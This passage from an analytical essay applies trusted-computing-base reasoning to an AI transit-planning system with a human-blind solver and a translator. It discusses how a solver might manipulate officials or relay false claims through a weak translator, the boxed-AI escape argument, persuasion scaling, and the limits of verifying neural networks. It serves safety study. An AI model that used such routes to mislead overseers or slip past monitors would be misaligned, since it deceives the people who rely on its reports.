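| Mediator | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Operating system and hardware | Inside | Inside | Inside |

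The translator can therefore be untrusted for the policy that routes are correct, but it is part of the trusted base for the other two policies, whether or not anyone can make it trustworthy.

### Ignorance as a trusted assumption

The most important question for the analogy is whether the solver is inside the trusted base under the manipulation policy. A trusted-base argument holds whatever the components outside the base do, as the seL4 proof does for user programs. But the case for a human-blind solver depends on the solver not knowing enough about people to manipulate them.

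Kumar and Garrabrant rely on the solver having no human model when they treat reviewers' approval of a transit design as good evidence. The policy holds only if the solver meets this specification, so by the test the solver belongs to the trusted base.

Suppose 1,000 networks would pass the mediator's check, and one of them would mislead the officials because its weaknesses are ones they happen to overlook. If an ignorant solver is equally likely to choose any of the networks, it chooses the misleading one on average once in 1,000 runs, even if its goals are bad. A solver that understands the officials and is aiming to mislead them can choose it every time. Ignorance makes the harmful outcome unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and a trusted-base argument has to cover the worst case.

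The solver's training pipeline is also part of the trusted base, because it determines what the solver knows. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. A designer who relies on limiting the training data this way also relies on whoever assembles it. If someone adds transcripts of city council meetings to a collection of traffic data, the solver may learn how officials argue and what persuades them. It would still produce good routes, so people might not notice.

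The trusted base for the manipulation policy therefore contains both models and both training pipelines, which is nearly the whole system. The design can still be useful, because the solver has to meet only one requirement, ignorance of people, and that may be easier to check than good conduct in general. Garrabrant hopes that inspectors could one day make such a check by distinguishing thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. But the solver is the most powerful component in the system, and the designers can't assume it will be harmless whatever it does. They need evidence that it is ignorant of people.

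### Whether the translator can filter the solver

A defender of the design could reply that the solver's knowledge should not matter, because its results reach the officials only through the translator, which can withhold anything suspicious.

Under the test, this reply works only if the translator's specification covers every output the solver could produce. The translator must explain an honest solver's results fairly and also protect the officials when the solver has chosen its output to exploit the translator's weaknesses. Suppose the formal problem counts average travel times, and the solver returns a network whose buses reach the hospital just after the night shift begins. The routes pass the mediator's check. To warn the officials, the translator would have to notice a flaw that the solver may have selected because the translator would miss it. Since the design calls for a weak translator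 and a powerful solver, the translator seems likely to miss it.

Designers could instead reduce the solver's freedom. If the mediator would accept any of *k* answers, the solver's choice among them can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of information. With 1,000 acceptable networks, that is about 10 bits. If the mediator accepts only the best network and settles ties by a fixed rule, then *k* = 1, and the answer carries no information beyond what the problem determines. The solver is then outside the trusted computing base, even if it has a lot of information about the officials, and the mediator is inside it instead.

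This method suits problems with one best answer that software can verify. For many large problems, solvers find good answers without proving that nothing better exists. Other tasks, such as designing a drug or writing a program, have a vast number of acceptable answers, which leaves the solver some room to choose.

The reply therefore succeeds only if the filter works against every possible output, in which case the solver does not need to be human-blind for this policy. If the filter works only against the outputs of a human-blind solver, the policy still depends on that blindness, and the solver stays in the trusted computing base.

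Designers might want both protections anyway. Suppose the filter has a 20 percent chance of failing against a knowledgeable solver, and the solver has a 10 percent chance of being knowledgeable. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is 2 percent. They may well be correlated, because one company could train both models on overlapping data and make the same mistake twice.

### Authority and capacity

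A kernel differs from a human-blind solver because kernels limit authority, while the proposal for a human-blind solver limits capacity. A component's authority is what it is allowed and able to do to the rest of the system or to the world. Its capacity is what it can represent or work out, regardless of what the rest of the system lets it do.

OpenSSH's unprivileged process has very little authority. It can still compute everything it could before privilege separation, and the design does not depend on what information that process holds.

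An administrator can look up who has root and revoke it, but there is no similar list for a neural network's knowledge, which training spreads across a very large number of learned weights. A component can also regain capacity by reasoning. A process can't gain root by reasoning unless the system has a flaw, but a solver that studies travel data might infer when people sleep, where they work and which delays they tolerate. A kernel can deny the solver authority to open a file about the officials, but it can't stop the solver from drawing conclusions from the files it needs.

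Security engineering sometimes relies on ignorance, as when encryption protects a message because attackers don't know the key. But engineers choose keys at random, so a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ equally likely values, and knowing other things about the world does not help anyone guess it. Human psychology is not random in this way, and people leave evidence of it in most of what they write and build. Engineers also count the components that handle the key as part of the trusted base, just as a solver whose ignorance matters is part of it under the test.

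The translator needs to model people well but could have very little authority. A mediator could stop it from signing contracts, changing the budget or contacting anyone except three named officials. These useful limits would hold even if the translator were malicious. But manipulation requires only the authority to send someone text, which a translator needs to do its job. *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility*, an essay about designing automated systems, mentions the long-standing argument that an AI confined to a text connection could still trick its users into letting it out. A mediator can limit what the translator does itself, but the translator may still persuade the officials to use their own authority.

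### Human models outside the specification

Another proposal would keep human models out of the trusted base without withholding knowledge of people from any component. Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who works on formal verification, makes it on his blog, Structure and Guarantees. He starts with the difficulty of formally specifying human values. He argues that, to an engineer, people resemble a legacy system, which is old, complicated software that nobody designed to be easy to describe. Any two human concerns may interact, so a proof may have to deal with every pair, which means 45 pairs for ten concerns and 4,950 for a hundred.

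His solution is end-to-end proof, a technique that Chlipala (2018), in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, had earlier presented as an alternative to the arms race between attackers and defenders. Suppose a system has layers with specifications *S*₀ at the top, which describes what the system should do, down to *S*ₙ at the bottom, which describes the hardware's basic parts. Engineers prove that each layer meets its specification if the layer below does:

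*S*ₙ ⇒ *S*ₙ₋₁ ⇒ … ⇒ *S*₁ ⇒ *S*₀.

Together, these proofs establish that *S*ₙ implies *S*₀, so people need to audit only the top and bottom specifications. A mistake in the middle either makes one of the proofs fail or does not affect the result. For example, suppose an application's proof assumes that a number that grows too large wraps around to zero, but the compiler's proof does not guarantee this. The two proofs will not fit together, and the engineers will discover the mistake.

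Chlipala and his colleagues used this method on a network-connected lightbulb, and their proof covers both software and hardware. The proof uses the rules of the programming language, but the statement that people have to audit does not include them. The result still rests on assumptions about the physical world, and it does not cover physical failures such as a fire in the switch that controls the bulb.

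Chlipala suggests that human models could become internal details in the same way. A future AI might build sophisticated models of people and prove that using them serves its overall goal. The top-level specification would not mention people, and the models would be outside the trusted base. If a model were wrong in a way that mattered, the proof would fail.

"Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility" describes a related design, a fully automated factory whose exterior interface receives people's requests and delivers the goods. Inside, no machine has to understand ordinary language or work safely beside people, and the software may be incomprehensible to humans as long as formal proofs show that it follows the specification. The interior resembles a human-blind solver, but its walls are there to protect the AI from the complexity of human life so that its reasoning can be efficient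 and traceable. The essay calls this a mirror image of keeping an AI in a box. Because the factory's safety depends on formal proofs, a program inside that learned psychology would still have to follow the specification.

Both ideas would satisfy the test, because neither relies on ignorance, but they presuppose a great deal.

- **A suitable goal at the top.** Someone has to find a specification that leaves people out and still produces what people want. Chlipala concedes that we may not be smart enough to write one. Of the three bus-network policies, only the correctness of the routes has such a specification. A policy against manipulating officials is about people by definition.
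- **Adequate assumptions at the bottom.** A proof that a bus network will get people to work has to assume something about how people travel. A programming language can drop out of the final statement because engineers can define precisely what each instruction does on the hardware. Nobody has a comparable description of people. Chlipala suggests that formally verified AI scientists might fill this gap by studying them.
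- **An AI that people can prove things about.** Chlipala himself notes that there are no rigorous proofs about complex AI systems of the kind that alignment researchers discuss, because those systems either do not exist yet or are too unstructured.

The factory also needs a correct interface. Its specification has to describe the goods and rule out harms such as toxic emissions, which a customer might not think to mention. According to the essay, people must still characterize their concerns properly, which is the translator's job in the bus example.

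### When concentrating trust helps

A critic could say that confining human modeling only moves the risk of manipulation from a large AI to the translator. The same objection applies to OpenSSH, where root is just as powerful in the monitor as it was in the original server.

Concentrating trust is a gain only if designers can assure the concentrated part better than they could have assured the whole. Let *p*_W be the chance that an undivided system violates the policy after designers have spent a given effort on examining it. If they spend the same effort on a divided system, let *p*_T be the chance that the translator violates the policy, and *p*_I the chance that the policy fails because the separation breaks down or the solver is not ignorant after all. If the two failures are independent, the split helps when

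1 − (1 − *p*_T)(1 − *p*_I) < *p*_W.

Suppose *p*_W is 20 percent and *p*_I is 5 percent. If concentrating on the translator reduces *p*_T to 8 percent, the total risk is about 13 percent, and the split is worthwhile. If *p*_T is 18 percent, the total is about 22 percent, and the undivided system is safer. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities for AI systems, but the inequality shows that moving the risk into one place does not by itself make the system safer.

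There is clear reason to expect a gain from making a kernel smaller, because seL4 was small enough for its team to prove correct, while a kernel the size of Linux is too large for that.

The proof is essential because isolation shifts the burden of verification to whatever enforces it. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out that engineers can isolate software behind a protection mechanism instead of analyzing it, but must then verify that the mechanism does everything its specification requires. He reports that such proofs are now possible for kernels, cryptography and compilers. All three have specifications people can write down. A translator has no comparable specification for "explains the plan fairly", so making it smaller does not by itself make a proof possible.

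A separate translator could still be easier to assure for less formal reasons. Its job is narrow, so testers can concentrate on conversations in which it might mislead someone. One translator could also serve many solvers, so several organizations could share the work of examining it. But reuse would also make its flaws more damaging, since a weakness that misled officials in one city would probably mislead officials in others.

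Splitting the system does not guarantee these advantages. If a company only instructs a general-purpose language model to translate, the model still contains everything it learned in training. Inspectors have to examine the same large network they would have faced without the split, and also check that the components are separate and that the solver contains no model of humans.

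## Whether a translator can be both small and weak

A company that does not want to examine a large general-purpose model could use a smaller one as the translator. The analogy with a trusted computing base makes this attractive, because a small translator should be easier to examine and less able to mislead people. But being small is separate from being weak. A neural network is small if it has few parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and weak if it can do little harm. In OpenSSH, the code that runs as root is small but very powerful, while the much larger process that handles network data is weak because the operating system denies it authority. A translator needs the authority to send people text, so its weakness would have to come from a lack of capacity.

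### Why counting parameters is not like counting lines

Less code means fewer expected faults because many faults in code are local. When the seL4 team found a comparison with the wrong value, they could correct it without rewriting the kernel. A parameter in a neural network has no specification of its own, so nobody can say that a particular one is wrong. If a translator learned to leave out figures that officials dislike, that habit would depend on many parameters that also help it write clear sentences. There is no reason to expect that halving the number of parameters would halve the number of such habits.

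Manipulation may not be a fault in the engineering sense, because a model that learns to persuade people of wrong answers is doing its task well if training rewards it for approval.

A limit on parameters does restrict how many facts a model can store. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language:

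*N* = *N*_fact + *N*_proc + *N*_ling.

Earlier research estimated that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so one with 8 billion parameters could hold at most 2 to 4 gigabytes of facts. Li tested models on 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, such as the year a particular museum opened. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size.

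Reasoning ability, by contrast, has risen quickly for models of a given size. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) introduced a measure called capability density, a model's ability per parameter. Li cites a doubling time of about 3.5 months. At that rate, density grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.5), or about 11, in a year. A rule that limited translators to 8 billion parameters would soon admit models that reason as well as the 86-billion-parameter models of a year before. The exact rate is uncertain because density is a relative measure based on benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports a similar trend for fixed hardware, with models that run on a MacBook Pro going from 10 to 47 on a composite index of tests in 24 months.

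A small translator would therefore know little about obscure matters, such as how a particular official voted ten years ago, but a manipulator could do without most of that knowledge. Predicting that people dislike losses or skip long tables does not require it, and the officials reveal much of what else a manipulator would need in conversation.

### What translation requires

The city's request for a bus network doesn't specify whether people struggle to get to work because journeys take too long or because fares cost too much. The first reading leads to the formula that minimizes travel time, while the second needs a term for fares, which that formula lacks. To choose between them, the translator has to estimate

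P(meaning | words, speaker) ∝ P(words | meaning, speaker) × P(meaning | speaker).

Both factors on the right describe the speaker, the first how she expresses herself and the second what she is likely to want. Suppose an official who has long journeys in mind would use this phrase 60 percent of the time, and one who has fares in mind would use it 20 percent of the time. If both meanings are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the phrase refers to long journeys is 75 percent. But suppose the speaker runs the welfare department, and the translator has reason to think she is four times as likely to have fares in mind as long journeys. The probability of long journeys then falls to 43 percent, and the formal problem about fares becomes the better guess.

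The translator can ask her which she meant, but a city with 200 districts has 19,900 pairs, each with its own weight, and no official will answer that many questions. The translator has to infer most of the weights from a few answers and judge which questions are worth asking.

The translator also has to keep track of people's false beliefs. Suppose an official asks it to leave the hospital's night bus unchanged, unaware that the operator canceled that bus last month. Taken literally, her instruction would leave the hospital with no night bus. To work out that she wants one, the translator must represent what she believes as well as what is true.

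The estimate above helps explain the doubt in *Thoughts on Human Models* that a system could specify vague tasks without modeling people. It also shows why the ability to model people is hard to limit to its intended use. A translator that can estimate how an official would phrase a wish can probably also estimate P(approval | explanation, speaker) and pick the explanation she is most likely to approve.

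### How well small models infer beliefs and personal details

Psychologists use the false-belief task to test the ability needed in the hospital example. One character puts an object in a box, a second moves it to a basket, and the participant says where the first will look. If the first character was away during the move, the right answer is the box. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 192 such passages to 41 models with public parameters and checked which place each model treated as more likely. The models averaged 56.4 percent accuracy (guessing would give 50), and accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The best score was 74.5 percent, from a 13-billion-parameter model that outperformed a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family. People scored about 82.7 percent.

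Easier versions of the task need far fewer parameters. In *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), three models with 1.7 to 3.8 billion parameters scored at the top of the scale on forward questions, which ask what a character will believe or do given what she has seen. They had more trouble with backward questions about false beliefs, which ask what she must have believed given what she did. Interpreting a request is a backward problem, since the translator must infer what an official had in mind from what she said. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025), networks with about a billion parameters scored above 80 percent on questions about what one character thinks another believes.

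Adding parameters doesn't improve every part of this ability. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did better when a character's belief was false and worse when it was true. A translator with this bias might assume that a well-informed official was mistaken and "correct" a request she meant literally.

Models can also infer facts that people never stated about themselves. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment that mentions a roundabout near an industrial area, the price of tea and snacks, and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. A reader can guess that the writer lives in Qatar and is about 30. Makhlouf and colleagues tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 525 invented conversations. Within two model families, the larger model did better. Across families, Llama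 2 with 13 billion parameters did worse than several smaller models, and the newer Gemma 4 with 12 billion beat another model with 14 billion. That Gemma model also graded the free-text answers, so its lead is less certain. The paper concludes that a model's size alone is not a reliable guide to this risk.

### How persuasion depends on size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, ran an experiment with 25,982 adults in the United States. They had 24 models write 720 messages, each 150 to 250 words long, on ten policy issues. Participants read one message from a model or a human writer, or no message, and then gave their opinion. A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. Each doubling of the parameter count added about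 0.9 points (1.26 per unit of its natural logarithm), so going from 7 to 14 billion parameters adds as much as going from 150 to 300 billion. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the leading models.

The researchers then examined why larger models were more persuasive. They scored each model on whether its messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Adjusting for this score weakened the link between size and persuasion, and models that scored 2 or less out of 3 had no estimated effect on opinion. This analysis was exploratory and can't establish a cause. If it is right, though, a translator too small to persuade would probably also be too small to explain a bus plan, because explaining one requires writing coherently and staying on topic.

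None of these models had special training in persuasion, so the results may understate what a model of a given size can do, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, an earlier version of the same study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by assigning 19 models to persuade 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom on 707 issues through conversation, and estimated how much each of several changes added to their persuasiveness.

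| Change | Added effect on opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| A second model selects the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one of about the same scale | 3.50 |

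Training and instructions could matter more than a tenfold increase in scale. When a second model selected its replies, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 went from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that developers can fine-tune very small models to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

The small model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a version of GPT-4o trained to predict changes of opinion chose among them. When the researchers instead trained the open models themselves on successful conversations, the gain was only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. The result shows that a small writer and a large selector together can persuade as well as a large model. An inspector who examined only the small network would miss the selector, which made the difference. A company could create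 such a selector by accident if it had a large model reject every draft explanation that officials seemed unlikely to accept.

Withholding information about the officials would probably do little to weaken a translator, since the gain from such information was only 0.43 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

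Limiting how much the translator can write has a larger effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people across 18,978 conversations in four experiments. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters and limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced its effect by 4.2 points, with no change to its parameters.

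A mediator could impose a limit of this kind on the translator. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as coached champions, who moved opinion by almost 10 points. Participants also felt that they had learned less from it, which is a drawback because a translator's job is to inform. The unrestricted AI's effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that decline would be little help to a city whose officials approve a network the same week.

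These experiments measured persuasion on political issues among paid volunteers, and persuasion can be honest. Nobody has measured how often a model of a given size can get officials to accept a worse plan. One finding bears directly on that risk. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

### How a strong solver could use a weak translator

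A translator that never tries to mislead anyone can still do harm on another component's behalf. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. It has authority from more than one source, and someone gets it to use one source's authority for another's purpose.

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine to run, recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced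 the billing records.

The user had no permission to change the billing file, and the compiler had it only to record statistics. Hardy points out that the output code was correct when written and became wrong when someone added the permission. A smaller compiler with the same permission would have made the same mistake. The compiler also couldn't simply refuse certain file names, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate.

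Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would have a capability for its statistics file, and each user would have to supply one for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct output there, and preventing this would not require a more sophisticated compiler.

In the bus-planning system, the translator is the deputy. The officials let it edit the formal problem on their behalf, and it also receives messages from the solver. Suppose the solver reports that it cannot prove which network is best, and proposes making the proof easier by reducing the weight on trips from the outlying district from 1.5 to 1. If the translator makes the change, the solver has changed the city's request without permission.

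Hardy's remedy works here too. The mediator could reject any weight change that came without a token from an official, and the solver would have no such token. This would protect the city no matter how weak the translator was.

But the translator also has the officials' trust, which tokens can't divide up. Suppose the solver gives a false reason for its proposal, for example, that buses can't use the outlying district's roads at night. A translator that knows little about roads or optimization has no grounds to doubt this, so it repeats the claim in clear and friendly language. The officials believe it and approve the new weight themselves. The solver has then determined the plan through a false statement, even though everyone acted within their permissions. To prevent this, the translator needs enough technical knowledge to question what it passes on, and it needs more as the solver gets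 stronger.

### Good at language, weak at planning

The translator might still be safe if the abilities it needs differ from those that make it dangerous. For example, it could interpret requests and explain results well but plan too poorly to work out how to win the officials over during several meetings. Other AI-safety work also relies on weaker models because they are weaker.

There is some evidence for a gap of this kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between predicting in words what someone thinks and acting on that prediction, and notes that models which can do the first do not always do the second. It also describes an experiment on two models with 7 billion parameters. Researchers could separately decode what a character believed and what was true from the models' internal activity, and altering that activity changed how well the models did on belief tests.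 Models of this size therefore already have a usable representation of other people's beliefs, and further training might teach them to act on it.

The persuasion experiments also suggest that a model can influence people without much planning. A single message moved opinion by almost 6 points. The selector that made the small Llama model more persuasive chose one reply at a time, and the most effective instruction was to supply facts. A translator that plans poorly would be less likely to carry out a long campaign of deception, but it could still mislead the officials in the bus example by leaving one figure out of one explanation. The translator also needs some planning to decide which questions to ask and in what order.

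To test the defense, researchers could compare translators that are equally faithful at turning requests into formal problems but differ in how well they plan. They would instruct each translator to get a worse network approved over several meetings, then count how often volunteers playing the officials agreed. If the worse planners succeeded much less often, this would suggest that designers could remove much of the danger without losing the translation. Each translator would also need extra training and a selector, since the small Llama model seemed a third less persuasive before it had a selector. Researchers would have to repeat the test for each new translator, because a newer model with the same number of parameters may plan much better.

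## What auditing means when the component is a neural network

An experiment with volunteers shows only how a translator behaved in the conversations they had with it. Auditors of a security kernel also want grounds for believing that the kernel will behave correctly on inputs nobody has tried, and they get these by comparing its code with a statement of what it should do. A city that wanted the same assurance about its translator would lack much of what a kernel audit depends on.

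### What a kernel audit needs

An audit like the one behind seL4 depends on:

1. a specification precise enough for people to tell whether the component has failed;
2. code that people can read, so that they can connect each part of it with some part of the specification;
3. behavior that follows from the code, so that what auditors conclude from reading it still holds when a machine runs it.

A neural translator comes closest to meeting the last requirement. Its weights and the program that runs them determine its output, apart from the random choice among likely words that developers usually add. This is slightly less exact than for a kernel, because different processors and software versions can round at different points. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between programs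 that prove properties of networks. The organizers had to hold the software version and processor constant, because rounding could otherwise decide whether a borderline output broke a rule.

Readability is a bigger problem. Auditors could read the program that runs a language model, which is mostly matrix multiplication, but they would learn almost nothing about what the translator tells officials. That depends on billions of weights, which have no names, comments or individual purposes. *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion piece in The Next Web, applies Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor to AI models and concludes that nobody can inspect such weights the way they would audit a small kernel. It adds that a model is not tamper-proof either, since a document it reads can override its instructions.

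Better tools might one day make the weights readable. They would not supply the specification, which people have to write.

### Why "does not manipulate" is hard to specify

In the bus example, the outlying network saves 500,000 minutes a day and the city-center network saves 600,000. The weight of 1.5 raises the outlying network's score to 750,000, so the solver ranks it above the city-center network. Suppose the translator writes, "The recommended network scores best, with savings of 750,000 minutes a day."

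An official who chose the weight knows that these are weighted minutes, so the sentence tells her what she needs to know. Her colleague joined the project last week and has never heard of the weights. He concludes that the recommended network saves more travel time than the alternative, when it saves 100,000 fewer minutes. Whether the sentence informs or misleads depends on what the reader knows, so no rule based only on the text can classify it correctly.

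A specification would therefore have to mention the listener's beliefs. One candidate is that a message *m* must never make a listener less confident of the truth *t*:

P(*t* | *m*, listener) ≥ P(*t* | listener).

If the new official first thought either network equally likely to save more time, and is 95 percent sure of the wrong answer after reading the sentence, his confidence in the truth has fallen from 50 to 5 percent. The message violates the rule, as it should, but so would an honest report of a passenger survey that happened to point the wrong way. And if he already believed that the outlying network had no downside for the city center, a translator that noticed this and said nothing would satisfy the rule, because his confidence would not change.

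It seems natural to also require that the translator chose its words to inform him rather than to win his approval. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is trying to predict rare failures from a model's internal workings. He regards the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as an unsolved technical problem. He suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model toward either goal, and he considers what to aim for the most neglected part of the agenda. So even ARC, which hopes to see inside models, does not yet have a definition of what it should look for.

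Checking a rule about listeners also requires knowing what the listeners believe, so the auditors would need their own model of humans and would have to trust it.

A fixed rule, such as requiring the unweighted savings of both networks, would have prevented the misunderstanding above, but fixed rules cover only the ways of misleading people that somebody has already thought of.

### A trusted base that is probabilistic and opaque

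In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that building a system around a language model makes the system's trusted computing base probabilistic and opaque. Their definition of the term, a component or assumption that an attacker can't influence, differs from the one used here, but their argument applies equally to a component that must work correctly for a policy to hold. They contrast this with a hardware feature that marks regions of memory as data so that the processor never executes what is stored there. Programmers can build defenses on that feature because it works every time, and it would be of little use if it only usually worked.

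They give three reasons why a language model is a poor foundation.

- A model that acts as a reference monitor might correctly refuse 99 percent of forbidden requests, and an attacker can exploit the remaining 1 percent.
- Engineers can prove properties of conventional components, but nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy.
- Models represent their inputs as points in a continuous space, and attackers can search this space efficiently for inputs that look harmless and still cause a violation.

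Randomness is easier to remove than opacity. If developers make the translator always pick the most probable next word, it should give the same answer to the same request each time, apart from rounding errors. A failure rate of 1 percent would then be the share of requests that go wrong, and someone who wanted a failure would have to reword his request instead of repeating it. Testers could reproduce each failure they found, but they still wouldn't know which requests made up the 1 percent, so opacity is the more serious problem.

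A small failure rate adds up over many attempts. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a translator writes 300 explanations for a city (*n* = 300), each with a 1 percent chance of misleading someone (*p* = 0.01), the chance that at least one misleads someone is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The chance passes one half at the 69th explanation. To reduce the overall risk to 5 percent, the designers would have to cut the failure rate to about 1 in 5,800.

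Real failures are unlikely to be independent. If the translator fails only on questions about night buses, a city where nobody asks about them will see no failures, and one where people ask constantly will see many. For the same average failure rate, this clustering lowers the chance of seeing any failure at all, but it also lets an attacker look for the questions that trigger failures.

An attacker does better than the formula because he doesn't choose his attempts at random. Suppose the translator misleads people only when seven yes-or-no features of a request all have particular values, such as whether it mentions a deadline or contains a table. If all combinations are equally likely, one random request in 128 (slightly under 1 percent) causes a failure, so someone trying requests at random would need 128 attempts on average. But if an attacker can tell from the translator's answers whether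 each change brings him closer, he can start with any request, change one feature at a time, keep the changes that help, and succeed by the eighth attempt. He can then reuse the request that worked, which raises the translator's failure rate on his requests to close to 100 percent.

In the bus system, a company that hopes to run the new routes could do this through the documents it submits, and the solver could do it through its reports. Training can have a similar effect without an attacker. The ARC researcher points out that training heavily adjusts a model's parameters to make the model look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

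### What verification programs can prove

Christodorescu and colleagues are right that nobody can prove a language model will always follow a policy, but researchers can prove some things about neural networks. In one competition for programs that verify neural networks, each problem consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. A typical condition is that an image classifier gives the same answer however the pixels change within a small range. The program must either prove that the condition holds for every permitted input or produce an input that breaks it.

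Most of the best programs start with the range of each input and calculate, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every value the network could produce. If the final range meets the condition, the proof is complete. If the range is too wide to show whether the condition holds, the program divides the problem into cases and tries again, and the number of cases can grow very quickly.

The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94 percent) in the main part of the competition. Its results varied considerably with the kind of network.

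| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
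| All problems in the main track | up to 138 million | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

These rates are not directly comparable, because the designers of some problem sets removed the cases that a basic method could already prove. Still, size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The transformers matter most here, since language models have the same basic architecture. The transformers in the competition are about 100,000 times smaller than a translator with 8 billion parameters, and their designers had already simplified them, partly by reducing the number of layers.

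The aircraft networks come closest to a kernel audit. Each one takes five numbers that describe the position and motion of two aircraft and recommends a turn. Engineers can state what it should recommend for given ranges of those numbers. The winning program settled every problem.

The sentence classifiers are the closest thing in the competition to a translator. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. The designers reworded sentences without changing their meaning and asked for proof that the classifier would treat all the versions alike. Although the designers had trained these 4,000-parameter networks to resist such changes, the winning program refuted 61 percent of the claims through deliberate search.

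This result is limited as evidence about language in two ways. The proofs start from 30 numbers that a separate, larger language model computes for each sentence, and that model remains unverified. The proofs also cover every point in a box around the variants, and some points that refute a claim may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

A general guarantee for a translator would have to cover whatever officials might type. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows why testing can't provide one. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and a verifier that sees only inputs and outputs may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible requests of 20 pieces. Looking inside the model can help, but only if the permitted inputs have enough structure for a verifier to treat many of them at once.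 Designers could also limit how sharply a model's output responds to small changes in its input, which would make proofs easier but prevent the abrupt shifts of attention that some tasks require.

Relying on a verifier also adds it to the trusted computing base. Of the thirteen programs that competed, eight gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, did so 94 times. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner did. But ACT made 10 errors on other problems, and a false proof on the transformer problems would be hard to catch because that set omits most cases with known counterexamples.

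Vibecheck, the program in second place, has no recorded errors, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. Isabelle can produce proofs that a small separate checker can confirm. If Vibecheck did the same, nobody would need to trust its code. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

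In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its task. They trained 151 tiny one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92 percent of the time.

The simplest proof of this is to run a model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, which is easy here but impossible for anything much larger. So the researchers examined the models and found that each one attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, and that the order of the numbers hardly matters. Using some of these findings, they could cover all the inputs by checking only sequences with at most three different numbers.

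| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
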